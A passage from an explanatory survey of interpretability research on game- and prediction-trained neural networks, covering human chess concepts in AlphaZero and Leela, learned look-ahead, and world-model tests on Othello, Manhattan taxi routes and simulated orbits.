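A simulation in the same study suggests a non-biological reason for the resemblance. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. Similar curves appear in language models' representations of colours, dates and years. Any system that has to keep many ordered values distinct in a limited space, while treating neighbours as similar, may develop such a curve. The likeness between Claude and a mouse is therefore good evidence that they share a solution to encoding position, but weak evidence that they compute position in similar ways.

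The known parts of the computation suggest that Claude tracks position differently from a mouse. A mouse's brain updates its place cells using the animal's movement and the landmarks around it. Claude, which doesn't move, estimates its position in the line from the lengths of the tokens since the last newline.

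## Chess networks and concepts people had not named

A language model that represents numbers in tens may do so because people who count in tens wrote its training text. AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, learned without human examples. It started with the rules of chess and random weights, then played against itself. If its network represents ideas that chess players also use, it did not copy them from people. It probably learned them because they help to win games.

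### A policy, a value and a search

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, or have had few visits. When the search reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates its estimate of every move on the path. After many passes, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

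The search also supplies the network's training target. If 600 of 800 passes went through one move, the target probability for that move is 75%. Training brings the policy closer to these shares and the value closer to the final result of the game. The network learns to predict, without searching, what a search would find. A better network makes the search better, which improves the target. The loss doesn't use human moves or ideas about chess.

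### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in the network. They programmed 116 concepts and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation formula. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to ones that combine many details of the position, such as king safety. For each concept, they trained separate probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's million training steps, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

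The probes could read many of these concepts accurately from the trained network. They did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so most of their accuracy came from what the network had learned. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. Other concepts emerged later in training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

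McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting weights approached the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen. Material (the pieces each side has) and space began to predict the value after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to do so after 8,000 and became important only from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero and also noticed that its handling of material improved first and its king safety later.

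AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of people. In recorded games from before 1800, players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero started with almost equal probabilities for all 20 possible first moves and narrowed them down as it trained. Its preferred moves also varied between training runs. In one well-known opening, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two others gave a similar share to a different reply that many experts consider equally good.

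These probes left much of the network unexplained. Most concepts became no easier to read after the middle layers, so the later layers must do something that the concepts don't describe. McGrath and colleagues also searched automatically for recurring patterns of activity, but could not explain most of those they found in the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measures of threats and material became harder to read from some parts of the network. Probes also can find only concepts that somebody has already defined.

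### Finding a concept before naming it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that some concept was more strongly present throughout the selected line than in the rejected ones, and they looked for a direction in the network's activity to represent it.

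Let z⁺ₜ be the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity at step t of the chosen line, and let z⁻ₜ,ⱼ be the corresponding list for a rejected line that branches off at step j. The task is to find a list of weights v that will

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j.

The weighted sum v·z is a score for the concept. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with activity (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights (1, 1, 1) also put the two lines in the right order, with scores of 1.6 and 1.0, but they use numbers that aren't needed. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes favours solutions that use fewer numbers. The calculation also has to exclude the case where all the weights are zero, which satisfies the inequalities but describes nothing. For plans that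 avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed, so the chosen line must score no higher than the rejected one.

This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The real layers are much larger than the one in the example, and the main one that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers. They restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

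Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters.

To test whether each concept was teachable, the researchers collected prototypes for its vector, which are positions where the vector's inequalities hold. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's policy, then tested it on the others. Training the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts.

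The second filter tested whether each concept was novel. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the main directions in which the activity varied, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from those directions. A vector passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, and fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts passed both.

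A concept counts as teachable here if an earlier copy of the same network can learn it, which does not guarantee that a person can. It counts as novel if it fits the network's activity on AlphaZero's games better than its activity on human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could also count as novel.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues therefore tested the concepts on four chess players who have all held world championship titles. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

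Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help. In an unscored teaching phase, they then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations from its search. Finally, they solved about four new puzzles per concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

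| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to a good square at once, and the grandmaster chose that move. AlphaZero first places the bishop where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, which slightly weakens Black's king, and then retreats it to the same good square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that works only because of that weakness. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught and two of four afterwards.

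The concept was new because it combined two familiar ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, in a position where common principles advise against it. The grandmaster described one of AlphaZero's plans for this concept as useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that players learn rules of thumb about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero applies the same ideas more flexibly. On this view, much of the knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack is about when to depart from those rules.

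Some concepts were harder to learn, including one that involved gaining space and keeping the pieces active while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before being taught it, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because there was no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers made this comparison for the student network, but not for people. The grandmasters may have learned only that the test rewarded slow or surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for such moves. At least one participant, Kramnik, was also already familiar with AlphaZero's style from analysing its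 games for the 2022 study.

The sample is also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The total gain was 11 puzzles, with eight concepts improving and two getting worse, and no set of whole-number changes that fits those counts gives a standard error below 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than reported.

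A move that differs from AlphaZero's can be better against a human opponent. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. The scores may also understate what the players had learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

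Teaching by example avoided having to put the concepts into words, but it also makes it harder to know what the players learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they fairly describe the study as a proof of concept. It provides reasonable evidence that elite players can learn to find some of AlphaZero's unusual moves from a few examples, and weaker evidence that they learned the concepts represented by the vectors.

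### Looking ahead without a search

Chess players also calculate, thinking "if I go there, she has to take, and then I give checkmate". AlphaZero's search does this explicitly, but its network might also do something similar within a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, using its policy network without the search. This version of the network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. It receives the whole board as input, while the networks in the next section receive only lists of moves.

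The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only reply by taking it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's later move to h4.

Three interventions supported this:

- **Changing one square's activity.** The researchers altered a detail of each board that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activity on a single square from the altered board into its run on the original one. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the correct first move's odds by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was equivalent to a fall from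 50% to 37% on average.
- **Cutting one connection.** A particular attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first, which in the example is from h4 to g6. Setting this single attention value to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 values together had a much smaller effect.
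- **Blocking a piece's later moves.** In 78 of the network's 360 heads, attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where it would land on the second move. This lowered the odds of Leela's top move by a similar amount in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

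A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. But the puzzles were difficult tactical positions that Leela had solved, so the result may not apply to ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also did not identify the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

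Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares for one line often made Leela choose the other. Cruz also found signs that Leela represents the player's third and fourth moves, though the evidence for the fourth was faint. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head was most important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and no single head had a strong effect when the reply landed on a different square.

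This partly resembles human calculation. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a player picking a few candidate moves and working out the likely continuation of each. Leela also uses later moves to choose between earlier ones, but it processes all the squares together in a fixed number of layers, while a player can go back and calculate a line again. It is also unclear how Leela uses the opponent's reply. Probes could read the reply from Leela's activity, but changing the activity on the reply's square had little direct effect when the player's own moves used different squares. A human player who ignored the reply would be making a basic mistake. The reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or Leela may store it in a form that this intervention can't change.

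### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got much the same results as on solved ones.

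About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. They shifted the activity near the end of the network in a direction that gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. They also ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. Such positions had probably never come up in training.

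The intervention may do more than remove a bias towards safety. In a separate, general set of puzzles, the network with the intervention also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. But puzzles reward bold moves, so making any player bolder could improve its score. The last layers are also very useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 without its last layer.

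The modular-addition network did slightly better when researchers removed everything outside the mechanism they had found. But look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's output, and others can outweigh it, so researchers who know that Leela has computed a checkmate still can't be sure it will play the checkmating line.

### Do deeper layers leave human concepts behind?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that a chess network's representations become less human-like in deeper layers, and they describe the deeper ones as "alien". They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used probes to look for six strategic themes in its layers, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive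 a knight away). In the early layers, the best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85%. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50%, which is about chance, and 65%.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network plays this variant much worse than ordinary chess. The table gives the results for knight outposts, with all three types of probe trained on ordinary positions.

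| Probe | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Small neural network | 62.3% | 53.1% |

The neural probe's low scores in the last row probably reflect a lack of training data more than anything about the chess network. This probe is the most flexible of the three, and it receives the activity at all 79 input tokens, or about 81,000 numbers per position. With enough examples, it should do at least as well as the simpler probes. But the test collection has only about 100 ordinary positions per theme, and just 40 for Chess960, while McGrath and colleagues trained each of their probes on at least 50,000.

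The themes seem to become harder to read in deeper layers, and a lack of data doesn't easily explain this, because the simpler probes had the same number of examples at every layer. The network might have discarded the themes, or it might still encode them in a form that these probes can't detect. Once it has nearly computed a move, it may no longer need the information that led to it. Cruz suggests a similar explanation for why probes for future moves become much less accurate at Leela's last layer.

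The high accuracy in the early layers is also ambiguous, because those layers are close to the raw description of the board and a probe may detect an outpost largely from where the pieces stand. McGrath and colleagues checked for this by training probes on the input itself.

AlphaZero provides some evidence against a general drift away from human concepts in later layers. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues tested concept vectors on the same collection of strategic positions. In the last layer before the policy and value outputs separate, the vectors passed 92% of the tests on new positions. Pushing the activity along these vectors could also help AlphaZero find the moves that the themes call for, so the late layers can use these human concepts as well as encode them. This shows that a network can play superhuman chess and still have human concepts in its late layers. It doesn't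 refute the result of Lomasov and colleagues for their transformer, because the two studies used different networks and scored their probes differently.

Low probe accuracy alone can't show that a layer contains concepts foreign to people, because a layer with no concepts would also produce low accuracy. To establish this, researchers would have to identify what the deeper layers represent and show that changing those representations alters the network's moves.

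## Othello, taxi routes and orbits: whether a predictor learns the process behind its data

Unlike Leela, a network that receives only a list of moves must either compute the position from them or rely on which moves tend to follow which. Researchers say a network has a world model if it represents the state and rules of the process that produced its data. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a narrower working definition that interpretability research has converged on, in which a world model is any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, such as the board. It is easiest to test for a world model when the rules are known exactly, so much of the evidence comes from board games, street maps and simulated planets.

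### A board that the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves does not include these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was represented by one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are occupied at the start. The tokens were arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on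 human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, and a network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes got the error down to 1.7%. A flexible probe may work out the board on its own, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, so Othello-GPT must have done most of the computation.

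Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by changing the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and those made after the change averaged 0.12. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, for which no memorised game could have supplied the right moves. Errors there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

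The weighted-sum probes had failed because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained probes to read whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Recovering the colour from the disc's owner and the player to move is therefore a version of the XOR problem, which no weighted sum can solve. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity was enough to change its moves, and cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

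The result doesn't depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

### Many local rules

A person following an Othello game from its move list would probably set up a board and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

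In 2024, researchers who traced single neurons concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the state of the board with a large number of local rules. One neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 with discs already on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player, as if the move had captured the row. It responds regardless of whose discs they were, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. It also works only for those squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere. Hundreds of neurons detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. Others respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because moves to the edges and corners are rarely legal early on.

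This resembles the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic in language models. It has the same weakness, because the researchers could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside the rules they found.

The network doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Most squares are full by then, and simpler cues may be enough to tell which empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these endgames, so the network seems to use both the board representation and the simpler cues.

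Othello-GPT therefore has a board, and uses it, but nobody has found a general capture rule like the one in the rulebook.

### Testing a map with routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. For example, Connect 4 could be played on a board 1,000 rows high until every column is full. A program that ignored the board and picked one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

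Their alternative comes from the theory of finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, and each allowed move from a state leads to exactly one next state. Othello and a taxi driving through a city both fit this description. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two states are not equivalent, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not from the other, though that sequence may have to be long.

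A street has four crossings, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and a taxi moves one crossing at a time, east (E) or west (W). Both moves are legal at crossings 2 and 3, so distinguishing them takes a sequence of at least two moves, such as EE, which is possible from 2 but runs off the end of the street from 3. If the taxi starts at 1, the routes E and EEW both end at 2, so a model with the right map should allow the same continuations after either. The compression test checks this. The routes E and EE end at 2 and 3, so the model should allow a further EE after E but not after EE. The distinction test checks this and gives two scores. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

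Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, or random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
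|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models score similarly on the older tests in the first two columns. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

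The researchers also drew the street map implied by the routes of the random-walk model, the best of the three. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets, adding a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes did not explain the errors in the model's map.

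Detours exposed the difference between the models. Here the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones:

| Turns replaced | Valid routes, shortest-path model | Valid routes, random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A forced turn would delay a driver who knew the city, but it wouldn't make them try to drive down streets that don't exist.

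### The map inside the taxi network

The strongest reply to the taxi study is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, the one with the impossible streets.

The researchers averaged the network's activity at each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, this identified the position correctly at least 90% of the time. They then tested whether the network uses the position to choose moves. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they shifted the activity to represent another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the right move for the new position. It never chose that move without the shift, and it chose the right move for the new position in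 only 8% of tests when they used random intersections for the shift.

The network also encodes how the intersections connect. The researchers inserted the activity for one intersection, gave the network a move, and looked for the intersection whose activity grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. A separate circular representation, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

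A network with this map can still make illegal turns because it sometimes misidentifies the taxi's location. It represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of only a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. On unfamiliar routes, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for an overlapping one can exceed it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection after every move raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

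Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activity identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, though 94 pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, when long continuations took the network into unfamiliar situations. Moving the destination further away, with the opening routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network treats one place as two. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test trips so that none required planning over longer distances than the training routes did.

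The defence applies only to the random-walk network. In the shortest-path network, the same method could reliably identify 12.7% of intersections, and a probe for the street connections succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues' probe had recovered the current position from the shortest-path network with 91% accuracy, but that figure was averaged over examples and came from a different type of probe.

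People can also find their way with inconsistent mental maps. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that students in San Diego tended to place Reno to the north-east, though it is to the north-west. The students seem to have inferred the direction from Nevada being east of California.

### From positions to forces

Routes and games have a finite number of states, but planets do not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for both cases, called the inductive-bias probe. The test examines how a network generalises when it learns something new from very few examples. Despite the name, it doesn't read a property off the network's activity.

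Othello shows how it works. The researchers assign every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two move lists leading to the same board have the same label. They fine-tune a trained network on 100 labelled examples, which means continuing its training on the new task, and record its answers for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises according to the board, its answers should have two properties. With φ(x) for the board after move list x, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's answer, they are:

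- m(x) = m(x′) whenever φ(x) = φ(x′), so the answers respect the state;
- m(x) and m(x′) often differ when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), so the answers distinguish between states.

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always gave the same answer would respect the state perfectly without distinguishing between states. The scores run from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on the game had not helped.

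Other results in the same study, however, clearly show that training gave the transformer useful information about the board. In judging which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. A network may encode the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels can use any of it.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense, since they had learned to predict next moves. The taxi network similarly stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this makes the network more reliable, because confusing two such intersections doesn't lead to an illegal turn.

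For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then applied the inductive-bias probe, fine-tuning the transformer on small data sets whose outputs depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the motion under Newton's laws. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

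A more concrete test used the force of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

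A search of this kind returns some formula for any set of numbers, so strange and inconsistent formulas show only that no simple law fitted the predictions. They shouldn't be taken as five theories of gravity inside the network. The comparison method also had an advantage because it was given the masses, which the network had to infer.

Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the test to three general models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed each model a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models are well behind current ones.

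People, too, can predict well without knowing the right law. Michael McCloskey and colleagues reported in 1980 that many students expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, when it actually goes straight. People who expect it to curve can still catch a ball.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result partly to how the network received positions. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A weighted sum of the trained embeddings gave the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because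 the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have handled distances better than the embeddings suggest.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on plain coordinates, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun. They added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to handle small errors in earlier positions. These networks predicted orbits more accurately than ones trained on tokens, but what they computed depended on how many past positions they were given. The table gives the R² of the best weighted-sum probes.

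| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, decades before Newton explained them with a force. With two positions, an ellipse is hard to pin down, but there is another way to get the next one:

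next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. To predict well from two positions, the network has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force.

The networks given more past positions predicted better, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favoured Kepler's method over Newton's when a long history was available. The data also gave no reason to prefer Newton's method, because the 2025 simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every planet therefore moved in an exact ellipse, and both methods gave the same answers, like the different procedures for sums up to 9. The two methods would give different answers in a simulation where the planets disturbed each other's orbits.

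Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes rather than interventions, so it doesn't prove that the two-position network uses the force it encodes. Still, it is hard to see how else the network could predict so well.

### Data, tests and definitions

The cases give some support to each side of the dispute over whether sequence predictors learn world models.

Narrow training data explain much of why a predictor can fail to learn the process behind its data. When Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games did well. The version trained on championship games did badly, and its games failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Strong players avoid most legal moves, much as shortest paths avoid most legal turns, so a network trained on their games sees little of what the rules allow. The championship version also had less training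 data, with only about 112,000 games compared with 20 million random ones. But the taxi results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Training on noisy shortest paths, which provided more than ten times as many routes as exact ones, did not improve the compression score. Random walks provided three times as many routes as the noisy paths and raised the score tenfold.

The training objective also has an effect. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the shortest-path data when the network learns to predict several moves ahead instead of one.

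The choice of test also explains some of the results, but not all of them. The compression test doesn't distinguish a bad map from a long trip, and the orbit study tested its network on a force it didn't need to compute. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) also objects that fine-tuning a network to test it can corrupt the physics it has already encoded. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a representation that doesn't survive adaptation is of limited use, because people use large pretrained models by adapting them to new tasks. Probes have limits too, which interventions have addressed for Othello and the random-walk taxi network, but not yet for orbits.

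Some failures remain whichever explanation is right. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess models whose moves were legal between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. It then set them against opponents designed to steer the game towards positions where the model would make an illegal move. Against most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded in close to 100% of games. Average accuracy on games like those in training gave no sign of this weakness. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, includes a set of uniformly random games to test whether a network can still track the board when the moves follow no strategy.

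The rest of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Under the definition in the 2024 taxi study, a model recovers a map only if it allows every legal route and no illegal one. The random-walk network fails that definition, since 8.5% of its rides in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the map test included an illegal turn, but it easily meets the definition in *MetaOthello*. Beckmann and colleagues propose measuring separately how well the network represents the map, its position on the map, the legal turns and its direction of travel. In the training run they followed, the network learned legal turns and the direction of the destination before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Halfway through that run, it would have been wrong to say either that the network had a world model or that it lacked one.

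## Image classifiers and human vision

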